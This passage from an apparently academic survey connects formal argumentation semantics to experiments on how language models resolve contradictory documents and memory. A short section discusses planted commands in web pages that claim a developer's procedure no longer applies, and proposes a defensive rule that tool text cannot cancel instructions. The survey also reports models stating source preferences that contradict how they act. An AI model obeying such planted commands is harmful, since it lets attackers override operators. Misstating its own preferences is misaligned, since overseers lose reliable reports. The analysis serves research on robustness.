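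The link with Belnap's logic is looser. Caminada's labels IN and OUT resemble "true" and "false", and researchers have added a fourth label to the three so that an argument can be both accepted and rejected, which requires relaxing conflict-freeness. But the labels apply to arguments and Belnap's values apply to sentences, so the two can differ. With passages A and B, the arguments for 5 and 8 are both UNDEC, which looks like "neither", but Belnap's logic gives each sentence the value "both". One way to combine the theories is to leave any argument labelled OUT out of Belnap's record. Notice C would then make 5 simply true and 8 simply false, and notice D would return each sentence to "both".

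A firmer result concerns logics that minimise contradiction, such as Priest's. *An argumentation system for reasoning with conflict-minimal paraconsistent ALC* (2014) uses a paraconsistent version of ALC, a logic for describing classes of things and the relations between them. In this system, a conclusion holds in all the interpretations with the least conflict exactly when every stable extension contains an argument for it, though not necessarily the same argument. The result assumes stable semantics and this particular logic.

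### How people judge attacked arguments

These theorems do not determine which semantics to use when the semantics disagree. Theorists usually choose between them using examples or general principles. In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) object that both methods rely on the researcher's intuition. They cite Horty, who acknowledged doing no formal survey but reported that most people who heard one of the examples also doubted its conclusion. They therefore ran behavioral experiments.

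In one example from Rahwan and colleagues, the original argument is that Cody does not fly and so cannot escape by flying. A second argument, that Cody is a bird and therefore flies, attacks it. Two more arguments, that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat, attack each other, but either would defeat the claim that Cody is a bird. Grounded semantics accepts none of the four arguments, while both preferred extensions include the original one. Rahwan and colleagues found that confidence in such original arguments recovered about as much as it did with a single, undisputed defender, which favours preferred semantics. Confidence did not recover fully in either case.

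In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the test of simple reinstatement with more people. Participants read, for example, that the battery in Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt. They then read that the battery was changed that day, and finally that the garage was closed, so nobody had changed it. The 103 people who gave complete answers rated the first conclusion an average of 5.61 out of 7 at the start and 5.21 at the end.

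Some theorists take this gap as support for gradual semantics in which an argument that nobody has attacked ranks above one that has survived an attack. But hearing one objection may prompt people to think of more, which would also explain the gap. The experiments did not settle the matter. Showing all the arguments at once left the final rating about the same, and telling people the general rules beforehand raised ratings without closing the gap. The materials may also be partly responsible, because a closed garage does not rule out changing a battery at home, which makes the last argument a weak reply. Guillaume and colleagues add that people often see such attacks as mutual, in which case even Dung's theory would not fully restore the first argument.

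Their own study used texts whose attacks they had tested in advance. They put 130 students into groups of three to five. Each student marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed the answers with the group, and then answered again alone. When one argument defended another by attacking its attacker, most students accepted the defended argument. When there were two defenders that attacked each other, most still accepted the defended argument and left the defenders undecided. In a third text, three defenders attacked one another in a ring. Preferred semantics leaves every argument in that text undecided, but CF2, which does not require accepted arguments to defend themselves, accepts the defended argument. Most students agreed with CF2 after discussion.

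| Semantics | Final judgments predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Grounded | 49.2% |
| Preferred | 68.0% |
| CF2 | 72.4% |

There is strong evidence that preferred semantics matches people's judgments better than grounded semantics. The two differ on only 120 of the 500 judgments, all from the texts with two defenders, and the percentages imply that at least 94 of those 120 agreed with preferred semantics. The evidence that CF2 does better than preferred semantics is much weaker. It comes entirely from 50 judgments by 25 students about one text, of which 28 matched CF2, 6 matched preferred semantics and 16 matched neither. The students had discussed the text in five groups, so their answers were not independent. Before the discussion, 20 judgments matched CF2 and 11 matched preferred semantics.

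Cramer and van der Torre (2023), in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, take the evidence for CF2 seriously but object to its result for a ring of six arguments, *a* to *f*, each attacking the next. CF2 allows someone to accept just *a* and *d*, leaving out *c* even though neither attacks it. They propose a variant, SCF2, which allows only {*a*, *c*, *e*} and {*b*, *d*, *f*}.

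They also criticise preferred semantics, because an argument that every extension rejects can still affect the outcome. Suppose a library's guide and web page give different closing times, an anonymous comment calls the page a fake, and the guide warns that such comments are spam. The only preferred extension contains the guide alone. The web page is rejected because only the guide counters the comment, and the page contradicts the guide. Without the comment, either closing time would be acceptable, so someone could change the outcome by planting a text that nobody ends up believing. Grounded semantics leaves the closing time undecided with or without the comment. SCF2 makes the web page acceptable again, but it also makes the comment acceptable, even though the comment doesn't counter the guide's warning.

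Not everyone agrees that such experiments should decide the matter. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues regard these theories as accounts of how people should argue, and ask why data on how people do argue should count. Agreement with ordinary judgment helps a model that has to explain its answers, since users will find those answers easier to follow, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are right. The students were also told to accept any argument unless another gave a reason to reject it, which is a generous rule for anonymous web pages. I would give the result on two conflicting defenders more weight than the one on rings, because it has a justification besides its popularity, namely that the attacker is wrong if either defender is right.

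### Priority between sources

None of the four approaches supplies the ranking of sources it needs, whether as preferences in ASPIC+, entrenchment in AGM, marks of reliability in the extended four-valued logics or probabilities in the Bayesian calculation. Besides legal rank and reliability, Modgil and Prakken mention orderings of values or desires, which apply when someone is deciding what to do.

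The four approaches differ most clearly on conflicting instructions, as with the agent whose saved note and procedure file give different server addresses. Under AGM, the agent would obey whichever text came last. Four-valued logic would record that it has instructions for and against each server, but would not settle which one to use. Reliability also fits poorly, since a command is neither true nor false, and repeating a request for something forbidden does not make it more permissible. Argumentation with preferences fits better because the two instructions rebut each other and a ranking of their authors determines which attack succeeds.

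A developer can publish such a ranking. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave (revised in October 2026), contains an order of authority that can be used as the preference relation. If the order places developers above users and users above the output of tools, the procedure file defeats the note, provided the model can tell who wrote each text. When the two texts arrive without labels, as Pandey observed they often do, the model can't apply the ranking, and the grounded extension contains neither address.

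A ranking would not stop every planted command, either. A web page might include a statement that the developer's procedure no longer applies. This is an undercutting attack, which succeeds regardless of the ranking. To block it, the designer would have to add a rule that text from tools cannot cancel an instruction, and make that rule an axiom so that no later text could attack it.

The semantics would work just as well with users ranked above developers. Defending either order requires arguments about who is responsible for the system and who would suffer if it went wrong. Some of the systems that Modgil and Prakken discuss represent that debate within the framework, by treating "the developer outranks the user" as the conclusion of an argument that other arguments can attack. But when two arguments about the order conflict, choosing between them requires a further priority, and eventually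 a person or an institution has to set one.

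## How current models respond to contradictory context

The four approaches specify what a reader should accept from contradictory texts. Researchers have measured what language models do accept, usually without these theories in mind, but their results can still be compared with four formal requirements:

- Rearranging the texts should not change the answer unless their order carries information.
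- A second copy of a text from the same source should not change the answer.
- A model should accept a claim only if it has a reply to every objection to that claim.
- When nothing favours one side over the other, the model should not pick a side.

AGM revision does not meet the requirement about order, and the requirement about objections is specific to argumentation. The requirements also do not apply to every task. For example, a summary of a web page should include the page's false claims, even if no one could defend them.

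None of the experiments below includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

### Early results

Early studies seemed to disagree about how often models follow a passage that conflicts with their memory. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and their models ignored the passage and answered from memory about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that supported a wrong answer, and their models gave that answer about 96% of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) attributes the gap to the quality of the texts, because a passage with one swapped name still contains details that fit the original name.

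Fouilhé and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When they replaced a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim, all 31 models they tested became more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. But the two early studies also used different models, so text quality may be only part of the reason.

*CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly from memory. Its memorization ratio is the share of answers that match memory, out of those that match either memory or the false evidence. Every model scored below 50% when the input contained only a false passage, and above 50% when it also contained a passage supporting the remembered answer. A model that ignored its memory and treated the two passages alike would score 50%, so memory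 seems to have made the models favor the remembered answer.

With two passages, larger models had lower ratios than smaller ones of the same family. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible to false information. But the ratios fell towards 50% from above, so the larger models may have treated the two passages more evenly.

### One text against memory

Jeripity Venkata then tested five models on 450 questions about stable facts, such as who directed a film. Each question came with a one-sentence false answer. In one version, the model read the sentence and then the question. In another, it had already answered the question, and the user replied that a new source disagreed. For 100 of the questions, a third version told the model to use only the document, and a fourth told it to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often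 each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence, then question | After the model had answered | "Use only the document" | "Use your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

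The last two columns evidently leave out replies that gave neither answer. With those replies included, the rates in the final column range from 5% to 63%.

The instruction about which source to use had by far the largest effect. In argumentation terms, the document's sentence and the model's remembered answer attack each other, and the instruction supplies the preference that decides which attack succeeds. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly followed the instruction. Llama and DeepSeek often failed to, giving the document's answer even after the user had told them not to.

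The first column is harder to judge because nobody told the models which source to prefer, and without that preference the theory provides no correct answer to compare theirs against. Accepting an unsourced sentence 99% of the time is still unwise if an attacker might have written it, but that judgment depends on how reliable such sentences are, not on the theory.

The drop in the second column may have two causes: the model had committed to an answer, and, unlike in the first version, the user had pointed out that the sources disagreed. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the commitment, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

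After committing to an answer, most models were more likely to keep it when the fact was well known. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer for 94.6% of the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 71.0% of those with the most. Llama's rates were 84.6% and 53.8%, while Gemini's barely changed. This is roughly how models should behave if they weigh sources by reliability, since their memory is more reliable for famous films than for obscure ones. Without any document, the five models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so there was often good reason to distrust their answers from memory.

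Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar effect of popularity in 17 of their 31 models, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Larger models also tended to rely more on memory. Post-training had no consistent effect. On average, it made Qwen3 models 12.7 points less likely to answer from memory and Ministral-3 Instruct models 20.9 points more likely.

Their most worrying result is that the wording of the prompt changed the answer. When the context contradicted the capital it remembered for a country, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital if the prompt was in question-and-answer form. It gave it 71.0% of the time when the prompt was an unfinished sentence, "The capital of Poland is", and 95.0% of the time when that sentence began with "Of course". "Of course" hints that the answer is common knowledge, which might justify some change, but the plain unfinished sentence contains no such hint.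 If these answers express beliefs, they violate AGM's extensionality postulate, under which wording makes no difference. However, the researchers gave every model raw text without its usual chat format and limited its answer to ten tokens, so the results may not carry over to a chat assistant.

Some small models also barely responded to negation. Changing "is London" to "is not London" had little effect on the smallest Pythia model's preference for London but lowered the largest model's by 42 points.

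### How the speaker puts it

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of the false claim instead of the question. They expressed a false alternative to each of 3,462 facts in 19 ways, producing 65,778 expressions. After reading "The capital of France is London", for example, a model had to say whether Paris is the capital and, separately, whether London is. It counted as following the text only if it rejected Paris and accepted London. The context-following rate is the number of such cases divided by the number in which the model consistently followed either the text or its memory.

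The analysis tested 16 models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, using only facts that each model had learned. Statements that contradicted these facts were more persuasive than average when they were phrased as commands, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", or when they used appeals to authority, formal language, suppositions, emotional appeals or a tone suited to a small child. They were less persuasive when phrased as weak claims, rhetorical questions, counterfactuals or reports of someone else's belief.

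Much of this behavior is reasonable. An encyclopedia is better evidence than a claim that begins "my brother believes", and someone who says "if Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" is not asserting that London is the capital of France. Following "Suppose London is the capital of France" isn't necessarily a mistake either, because the speaker has invited the model to answer within the supposition. But none of the four approaches justifies believing a claim more readily because the speaker sounds like a nursery teacher.

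Du and colleagues found that larger models in the Llama and Gemma families followed the text less often, and that instruction-tuned models generally followed it less often than their base models. The size result agrees with that of Fouilhé and colleagues. It does not directly conflict with ConflictBank, where the size effect appeared when the input contained a second passage that supported the model's memory.

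### Which source wins

Researchers studying conflicts between documents need to prevent models from answering from memory. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) did this by using fictional people, buildings and companies. A model saw two tables about the same entity that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and had to choose between the two values. The study tested 13 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on 7,440 such pairs, showing each pair in both orders.

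The study first recorded the probability a model gave each answer when the tables had no named source. It then attributed the tables to invented sources, such as a civil registry and a social media user, and measured how much each probability changed. The comparison separates the effect of the source from any preference the model already had for one of the values.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. When the two tables had different types of source, the overall ranking was government first, then newspapers, then named people and social media users. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers, while a source's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

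Every model's ranking of the four types was transitive, so a model that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred government to individuals. ASPIC+ could therefore use such a ranking as a preference ordering, but formal methods can't settle whether the ranking is right. Schuster and colleagues point out that outside interests can capture institutions, and that members of marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account.

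Asking a model how it ranks sources is an unreliable way to find out. The researchers also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of comparison. In 38 of the 195 combinations of model and comparison, the model stated the opposite of the preference it acted on.

### Repetition

Repeating a claim was enough to overturn the ranking. Schuster and colleagues tested one government table against social media users who all gave the same conflicting value, and presented the users' claim in three ways. The results table shows the average change in preference compared with when only a single user contradicted the government.

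| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change |
|---|---|
| The same user's table, twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, with a table each | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named above one table | 6.2 points |

When the social media table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's table. The result was much the same whether the second copy came from a new user or the same one. When the second user's name appeared without a second copy of the table, the models still preferred the government's table.

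A model that changes its answer because one user's table appears twice clearly violates all four approaches, since none of them gives weight to a recognised copy.

A second user, by contrast, might provide independent evidence. Suppose the government registry is right 80% of the time, each user is right 60% of the time, and there are only two possible values. The registry multiplies the odds of its value by 4, and the two users together multiply the odds of theirs by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the model should side with the registry. If each user is right 70% of the time, their combined factor is about 5.4, and the model should side with them. The experiment doesn't specify how reliable each source is, so a model that sides with the two users isn't necessarily wrong. It is a mistake, however, to treat the same two users so differently when their names appear above one table.

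Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar effect in Pythia, an older model family. When the false statement about a capital appeared twice instead of once, every size of Pythia chose the false answer 85–97% of the time, and further copies had little additional effect.

Telling models to assess each source's credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as it had originally given when it appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government and social media sources conflicted, although the training had used only newspapers and named people as sources.

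The training also made the model respond more consistently across the two presentations with two users. But if the model now gives the second user little weight in both, it will undercount independent confirmation.

### Early passages and late ones

ConflictBank is one of two experiments that appear to disagree about which position in the input has the advantage. When the false passage came last, just before the question, the memorization ratio was 56.44% for Llama-2-7B and 38.97% for Llama-2-70B. The larger model therefore gave the last passage's answer in about 61% of the cases the ratio counts. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to favour later evidence.

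The other experiment, in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found a preference for the first passage in all seven models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It used ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 samples covering the six types of conflict described earlier. For misinformation, inferential and temporal conflicts, the model has to find one correct answer. For ambiguity, granularity and perspective conflicts, it has to write a balanced summary. The main measurements of position preference come from these summaries.

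The researchers estimated how much each passage contributed to a summary by removing passages and measuring how much less likely the summary became. They averaged over all combinations of the other passages, a way of dividing credit known as the Shapley value. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The equal shares are approximate because the number of passages varies between samples.

| Type of conflict | Average number of passages | Equal share | First passage's share |
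|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 2.9 | 34% | 69.0% |
| Granularity | 5.4 | 19% | 38.4% |
| Perspective | 4.5 | 22% | 35.0% |

One possible explanation is that the dataset puts the most informative passage first. The researchers checked this by shuffling the passages, and the first one still contributed 59.0%, 35.3% and 47.4%. This rules out the explanation if "first" means first after shuffling, as their argument requires.

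The two experiments measured different things, which probably explains most of the disagreement. ContextConflict measured how much emphasis a model gave each passage in a summary that should have included them all. One of its prompts asked for only two or three sentences, so a model that worked through the passages in order would run out of room before reaching the last ones. ConflictBank measured which of two incompatible answers a model chose immediately after reading the last passage and the question. A model could easily favour early passages when summarising and late ones when choosing an answer.

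Memory also affected the result in ConflictBank, because one of the two passages agreed with what the model had learned. The smaller Llama's ratio of 56.44% could reflect a preference for the first passage, for its memory, or for both. The two experiments also used different generations of models.

Limited space probably does not fully explain the ContextConflict results. In Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers compared the model's activations after reading all the passages with those after reading each one alone. The combined activations leaned towards those for the first passage before the model had written anything. They then shifted the activations back towards the average of the single passages, which raised Llama's accuracy on temporal conflicts from 19.5% to 38.7%. However, a method that only increased the model's general reliance on the context raised accuracy to 34.7%, so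 most of the improvement may have had little to do with position.

The results from Pythia don't fit a simple preference for early or late text either. Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells either before or after the false statement about a capital. Pythia-2.8B chose the false answer 92.5% of the time when the prose separated the statement from the question, but only 40.7% when the statement came immediately before the question.

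ConflictBank is the better test of whether models ignore order, because the models had to settle on one answer. A summary can give passages unequal space and still report every claim correctly, and Dung's theory does not require equal space. Favoring early text can be reasonable with real search results, because search engines usually put the most relevant page first. Once the passages have been shuffled, their order carries no information, so any effect it has on the answer is an error.

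### Withholding an answer

Schuster and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which the model could reply that the question can't be answered. This is the right reply under nearly every approach discussed here, since the two tables are equally plausible and no sources are named.

Eight of the 13 models gave this reply a probability below 10%. This is a clear violation, because the reply was available and nothing favoured either table. In the main experiment, the models had to choose, so choosing was not a violation.

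The other five models used the option more often. If the type of source leads them to favor one table, they should use the option less once the tables have sources.

| Model | No named sources | Named sources | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.4% | 45.8% | −13.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.0% | 9.5% | −10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.9% | 41.5% | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.2% | 55.9% | +9.7 |
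| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.8% | 40.2% | +10.4 |

Only Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B moved clearly in that direction. Two of the others became less likely to answer after receiving information that affected which answer they chose. A careful reader could also decline to answer if the sources seemed equally good, but these models ranked some sources above others.

Opinions are a less clear case. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) gave nine models human-written arguments on 107 contentious issues, with the arguments balanced, split three to one, or all on one side. All the models changed their stance on many issues. With no arguments in the input, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time, but it refused far less often when given any arguments, even balanced ones.

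Triedman and Shmatikov asked the model to choose between two positions on issues that mostly have no objectively correct answer. Equal arguments on both sides would be a reason to withhold an answer to a factual question, but on these issues, without a ranking of the values involved, the theory gives no basis for calling it a mistake to choose one. The requirement about repetition also doesn't apply when three arguments outweigh one, because the three may give different reasons.

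### Admitting that sources disagree

A response can answer the question and still acknowledge that the documents disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether it does. A language model splits the response into claims and labels whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is the share of claims in conflict, so lower is better. A second score averages, over all claims, the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that either support or contradict the claim.

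Suppose the library's printed guide gives its closing time as 5 and its web page gives 8. If a model reads both and answers that the library closes at 5, the guide supports the answer and the web page contradicts it, so the whole answer is in conflict and the second score is 0.5. If the model instead answers "the guide gives 5 and the web page gives 8", each document supports part of the answer. The measure counts partial support as support, so it records no conflict.

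Gemini 3.5 Flash seems to label conflicts accurately. On ConflictBench, a collection of 2,293 examples from earlier datasets, it correctly decided whether a claim was in conflict 93.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of its errors and traced 28 to mistakes in the original labels.

Three models then wrote three-paragraph reports on 100 contested subjects, using documents known to contradict each other. The table shows the share of claims in conflict.

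| Model | No advice on conflict | Advice to hedge | Detailed rules on conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

About half the claims remained in conflict regardless of the instructions. Liu and colleagues call these results suggestive, partly because the scores depend on how the labelling model divides the text. If it splits "A reports X but B reports Y" into two claims, each half may count as one-sided even though the report is balanced. Under the detailed rules, the models had to attribute information to its sources, so they may have produced more such sentences. The table therefore can't show whether the rules failed or the measure missed their effect.

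A claim in conflict has the value "both" in Belnap's logic, so this measure tests whether a response reflects Belnap's record. Argumentation does not always require this. When notice C discredits the web page, the claim that the library closes at 5 is acceptable in Dung's theory, and a model may state it without qualification. ConflictScore would still penalise that answer, because the web page contradicts it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all documents as equally trustworthy.

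Models may detect more conflicts than they report. ContextConflict trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether its input contained a conflict. For most types of conflict, the classifiers worked well on activations from the middle and later layers. ContextConflict made the consistent inputs by removing passages, so the classifiers might partly have been detecting shorter inputs. Length can't fully explain the results, though, because the classifiers did little better than chance on news articles that differed in framing, where the consistent inputs were also shorter.

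Telling a model about a conflict can help it choose an answer. Liu and colleagues had four models answer questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with the help of search results. Each model then received the conflicts that ConflictScore had found in its first answer, and answered again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points over the first answers, and was 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with a prompt that only encouraged careful use of evidence. But Liu and colleagues did not have the models answer a second time without the conflict report, so some of the gain may come from having another try.

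One error shows the limits of this feedback. A model had correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that the law bans only its import and sale. After receiving the conflict report, it recognized the disagreement but resolved it by counting documents, and it changed its answer because several of them stated that chewing gum was illegal.

### Replies to objections

These experiments hardly test the requirement that sets argumentation apart, which is that a model should accept a claim only if it can answer the objections to it.

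| Experiment | Order | Repetition | Withholding | Replies to objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Pythia only | Pythia only | no | no |
| Schuster and colleagues | used both orders as a control | yes | yes | no |
| *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* | mainly emphasis in summaries | no | in some questions | in some questions |
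| Liu and colleagues | no | no | admitting conflict only | no |
| Triedman and Shmatikov | randomised | no | prompts asked for a choice | no |

Experiments by Jeripity Venkata and by Du and colleagues examine which source a model prefers and how wording affects that preference, but they don't test any of the four.

ContextConflict comes closest to testing replies to objections, because some of its questions have a single correct answer that depends on several passages. GPT-5 scored highest on temporal conflicts (68.0%) and misinformation (61.5%), and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest on inferential conflicts (44.3%). But the published examples suggest that these scores reflect several abilities at once.

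In the misinformation example, the question is whether activating a certain enzyme reduces established lung scarring in mice. One passage reports that it does, and two others, which GPT-5 wrote to contradict the first, report that it does not. The correct answer is yes, but nothing in the passages discredits the false ones. A reader with only these texts should withhold an answer, but would get no credit for doing so. A model that answers correctly is using prior knowledge of the research, detecting something odd in the false passages, or guessing.

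In the temporal example, the question is which university a researcher attended in 2030. One passage places the researcher at Cleveland State in the early 2000s, and the other, dated December 2038, says the researcher has spent 14 years at Macquarie University. The two claims are compatible, so neither needs a defence. The model only has to subtract 14 from 2038 to find that the researcher had been at Macquarie since 2024, and was therefore there in 2030.

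The inferential example does contain a real objection. The question is whether the Czech conductor Miroslav Venhoda loved music. One passage says that Venhoda published a book on how to study Gregorian chant, and another says that people who write instructional books on music are often enthusiasts. A third says that a scholar may take up chant for historical or religious reasons. This is an undercutting attack, like the library's notice about its web page, because it gives a reason to doubt the inference but not a reason to think Venhoda disliked music. No passage counters it, so the claim that he loved music is undefended, and "uncertain" is the correct answer under both the dataset's labels and the grounded extension. But the score for inferential conflicts also covers questions about medical diagnoses and school science, so it does not show how often models handle an objection correctly.

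None of these experiments tests reinstatement, because none of the examples they describe includes a text that defeats an objection to another text. The retraction experiments by Park and colleagues come closer, but in those the user withdrew a premise, whereas notice D attacks an objection.

A test could use the four library passages. A model should answer 5 when it has the guide, the web page and notice C, and should report an unresolved conflict when notice D is added. As in the retraction experiments, the test should also include versions with an irrelevant withdrawal, such as a last notice that withdraws a change to the library's telephone number. Shuffling the passages and repeating one of them would show whether the model followed the attacks or only the layout of the text.

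## Whether models can work out acceptable arguments themselves

To handle a chain of objections and replies in ordinary documents, a model must first notice that one text is relevant to another. Some experiments remove that step by giving the model the arguments and attacks, or the premises and rules that generate them, and asking which claims are acceptable. A program computes the correct answer, so no human has to judge it.

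### Labelling a graph

The main early test is *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation* by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), published in a journal in 2026. They generated 60,000 random frameworks for training and 2,000 for testing, each with 6 to 25 arguments. The two tasks were to find the grounded labelling and to find all the complete labellings, which also determine the preferred and stable extensions.

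The researchers gave the models that had not been fine-tuned a prompt that set out the steps of the labelling algorithm. They also fine-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 on examples that listed each step with its reason. For the library notices, one step would read roughly "D attacks C, and D is IN, so C is OUT".

The table shows how often each model's answer was exactly right.

| Model | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
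|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 37% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48% | 54% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 49% | 58% |
| Llama-3, trained | 95% | 86% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5, trained | 97% | 88% | 90% |

The preferred and stable scores overstate the models' ability, because the researchers gave the models the correct grounded labelling before asking for the rest. Even with this help, the untrained models often failed the weakest condition in Dung's theory, that a set of arguments be conflict-free. More than half of the preferred extensions Llama-3-8B proposed contained arguments that attacked each other. After training, both models' proposals were always conflict-free.

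Li and colleagues describe four kinds of error in the grounded task. Models invented attacks, misstated labels they had already assigned, stopped before finishing the procedure, or reasoned in a circle. In the circular case, a model accepted argument 4 because its attacker, 5, was OUT, and put 5 OUT because 4 was IN. Grounded semantics does not allow an argument to defend itself this way, though preferred semantics does. A model would make the same mistake if it accepted the library's printed guide over its web page because the guide contradicts the page.

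The written steps mattered most on frameworks larger than any in the training data. With 26 to 35 arguments, Qwen2.5 was right 85% of the time when its training examples included the steps and their reasons, 72% when they included only the result of each step, and 68% when they included only the final answer. The figures for Llama-3 were 80%, 66% and 58%. Reasons may have helped more than results alone because writing a reason forces the model to look up an argument's attackers before labelling it.

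All these models are old, so GPT-4o's 54% is a poor guide to what current ones can do. The training result is still informative because it shows that a small model can learn the procedure almost perfectly, at least on random graphs like those it trained on.

### From graphs to premises and rules

*ArgGYM*, from September 2026, is a much broader test. It has 1,440 problems in twelve tasks, all based on ASPIC+, so the model usually has to build the arguments and work out which attacks succeed before it can decide what to accept. Six tasks ask for an analysis:

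- translate a description in words into premises and rules;
- list the premises and rules that support an accepted claim;
- explain why a claim is not accepted;
- label several claims as justified, overruled or undecided;
- do the same under other semantics, such as preferred and stable;
- predict which labels change after an update.

In the other six, the model changes the theory to produce a required result. It might have to defeat an accepted claim, rescue an attacked one, or do both at once.

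Nearly all the problems use meaningless symbols, so a model can't rely on what it knows about the world. In one, mk7 and its denial are both premises, and the denial ranks higher, so mk7 is overruled. One rule leads from mk7 to lq8 and another from lq8 to dv8, so dv8 is overruled too. The model has to label four more claims correctly to solve the problem.

A second, independently written solver agreed with the first on every claim's status. But *ArgGYM* does not add the transposed strict rules that ASPIC+ needs to guarantee consistency, and neither check addresses how this affects which answers count as correct. In a labelling problem structured like the married bachelor example, "married" and "bachelor" would both be marked as justified.

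The researchers tested 18 models, most of them at several reasoning-effort settings. The table gives the percentage of problems that six of the models solved completely, each at the setting where it did best. The problems come in fifteen levels of increasing structural richness.

| Model | All problems | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 | Last link | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4 | 88.1 | 76.5 | 92.9 | 71.8 |
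| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9 | 76.7 | 49.6 | 70.8 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 | 50.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.3 | 58.8 | 26.2 | 50.1 | 28.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.0 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.3 | 42.3 | 16.7 | 37.4 | 17.2 |

Models usually did better with more reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, rose from 61.5% at low effort to 82.4% at high effort. The test did not include any Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so current models may be able to score higher than 82.4%.

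### Nearly right answers

Models often got most of an answer right but not all of it. On the labelling task, Gemini 3.8 Flash fully solved 61.7% of problems but earned 97.1 out of 100 in partial credit, which implies that it labelled about 92% of claims correctly even in the problems it failed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fully solved only 34.2% and earned 89.7.

Complete correctness is the better measure for someone who needs a particular answer. Suppose a model labels notice D as IN and notice C as OUT, then accepts the guide and rejects the web page. Half its labels are right, but it gives a closing time when it should report a dispute.

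An all-or-nothing score can also make a model look worse than it is, because a few scattered errors can make many long answers count as failures. The researchers checked for this in 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting, which did not include Gemini. In 45 of the 47 cases where the comparison was possible, the model solved more problems completely than it would have if its errors had been independent, so the errors were concentrated in particular problems. Formatting did not explain the failures either. Of 11,671 failed answers on the analysis tasks, 82.6% contained a wrong judgment and only six had the right content in the wrong layout.

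Models labelled claims less accurately when the derivation was longer in 19 of the 20 combinations, and when the claim was undecided in 16. The second result matters for conflicting documents, because "undecided" is the correct label whenever two sources contradict each other and nothing favours either. Many of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested also chose a side in that situation.

Explaining why a claim fails is the task most like the library's chain of notices. The model must find every point where the claim's support breaks down, name the attacker and the kind of attack, and say what defeats any counterattack on that attacker. In one example, a claim fails in three places, and two of the attackers survive only because further rules defend them.

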